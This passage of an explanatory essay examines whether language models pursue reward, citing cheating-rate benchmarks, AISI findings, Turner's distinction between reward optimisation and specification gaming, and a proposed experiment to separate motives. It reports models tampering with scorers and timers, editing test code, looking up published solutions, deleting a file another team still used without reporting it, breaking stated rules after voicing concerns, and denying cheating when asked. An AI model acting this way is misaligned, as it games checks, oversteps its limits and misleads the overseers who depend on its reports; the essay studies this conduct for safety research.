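They also cite evidence from inside a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The model was therefore using information about the grader to get reward, but it might have had any of several motives for doing so.

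### Current rates of cheating

Researchers have much more data on how often models cheat than on why. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows its figures and also includes others from the same test, taken from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

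| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent, but they don't measure how strongly the models pursue reward. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An agent that followed only the literal request would do the same, even if it did not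 pursue reward.

A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because a model that pursues a good grade will avoid cheating if it expects the grader to notice and penalise it. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats in these scenarios, but its 0.8% rate could result from caring about the work or from caring about its grade.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cheating and overreach together, although a model could do either for several reasons. A model's not mentioning its grader is also poor evidence that it is ignoring the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic, which monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 in sampled training episodes. Even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading, about 5% of the episodes showed signs that the model was aware of its grader.

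Counts of cheating also depend on what the detector finds. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to review other models' reasoning and actions on cybersecurity tasks, and treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise says its counts reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Anthropic writes in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a task that can be completed only by breaking the rules.

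### Models that know the rules

Some of this cheating meets the condition that the model knows what it is supposed to do. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

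Ignorance of the rules cannot explain these cases. But when a model breaks a rule to solve a security problem, the solution, the grade and the reward come together, so the model may be pursuing any of the three.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how much instructions affect cheating by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 attempts in all. With no warning against cheating, 41.5% of attempts passed, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Only 26.1% of attempts solved the task honestly. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Under these instructions, models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. In four models, a warning increased cheating.

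The fall has two possible explanations, because the warning said both that an answer from the internet did not count as doing the task and that such an answer would fail. A model trying to do the task would stop using such answers for the first reason, and a model trying to get a passing grade would stop for the second. Separating these explanations would require one warning that changed only what the user wanted and another that changed only what the grader would pass.

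### Turner's reply

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether this cheating showed that reward was the optimisation target after all. He replied that "reward hacking" had come to cover two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce an answer that scores well, such as storing the expected outputs of a test. Turner argued that almost everything researchers had seen was specification gaming, which his original essay had not ruled out.

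Specification gaming does not require a model to aim at reward. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received reward for them and then used them more and more. A policy-gradient update is enough to produce this pattern.

Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence for his view, because the model almost never edited a reward function that it could plainly access. He counts only 8 such cases in about 33,000 trials, while Denison and colleagues reported 45, but the rate is far below 1% either way.

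He is also cautious about models that write about wanting a high reward. Such a model might value reward itself, want it for some other purpose, use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitate the way people write about AI. Preliminary experiments by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, support the last possibility. Training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat, but didn't demonstrate it, could raise or lower how often the model cheated.

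Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022. A model that has read that clever AIs pursue reward may start to do the same, and developers could probably produce a reward optimiser on purpose. But he predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. A published result would prove him wrong if it showed a model trying to influence the reward signal itself without having been trained or told to maximise reward. The model would also have to choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time in varied situations.

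### The reply to Turner

The two kinds of behaviour are not always easy to tell apart. One of Turner's readers described a model that had to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer so that it always showed zero. Another answered that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. On that view, the model tampered with an input rather than the reward function itself, but it still interfered with the measurement instead of doing the work.

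A stronger reply is that today's models do not want the reward signal, but that this does not make them much safer. A reader of Turner's argument suggested that models such as o3 want to "solve the task", but treat the task as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. To such a model, tampering with the code that tests a program can count as solving the task. Unlike an agent with Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the model would probably not seize its reward channel. But it would have a reason to make bad work look good, and it could do so better as it became more capable.

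Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback and co-wrote the SmartVault study, holds a similar view. In November 2026 he warned that models are learning to game their grading because training rewards them for high scores rather than for helping people.

Højmark and colleagues' results, published after Turner's reply, support this concern, because they show a model whose honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. Their late version of o3 might count as a reward optimiser by the pizza test, but it would not refute Turner's prediction, because it did not try to influence the reward signal in the promise experiment. Turner is probably right that researchers have yet to find a model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake. But a model that pursues only the grader's approval would still have a reason to deceive the grader, so his conclusion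 is less reassuring than it might seem.

### An experiment to separate the motives

Højmark and colleagues' method could be extended to cases in which the task, the grade and the reward signal each favour a different answer. Researchers could choose a harmless programming habit with three forms, such as three styles of naming variables, and train copies of a model on invented documents about its situation. The documents would say that users want the first form, that the grader passes only the second, and that a recording fault sends the training algorithm full marks for the third, even though the grader fails it. Training six copies, one for each way of assigning the forms to these roles, would cancel out any existing preference for one form.

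Further copies would learn that training has ended, so that the system still records rewards but they no longer change the model. This would help to distinguish a model that values reward itself from one that seeks reward to avoid modification. The motives would predict these choices:

| What the model pursues | Rewards still change the model | Rewards no longer change the model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task | The users' form | The users' form |
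| The grader's approval | The grader's form | The grader's form |
| The reward signal itself | The form with the recording fault | The form with the recording fault |
| Another aim, with reward as protection | The form with the recording fault | Whatever serves that aim |
| Nothing beyond a fixed habit | The same form, whatever the documents say | The same form, whatever the documents say |

The researchers should first check that the test can tell the motives apart by running it on models they have trained to have each one. They would also need to confirm that each copy believes the documents and recalls them while it works, because a model that had forgotten the recording fault would seem not to pursue reward. Comparing versions from before, during and after reinforcement learning would show which stage produced the motive. Testing a model whose training text never mentioned AI would show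 whether the motive depends on stories about machines that want reward.

The last stage would test directly whether the model tampers with its reward. In a sealed simulation, the model could either complete a task for no reward or leave it undone and raise the stored reward. The tasks should vary widely, and the model should have had no training in tampering. If the model raised the stored reward in more than 70% of cases, that would refute Turner's prediction. If it followed the grader's preferences in the first stage and left the stored reward alone in this one, it would be aiming for a passing grade, and its developers should worry more about false evidence reaching the grader than about the model rewriting its reward.
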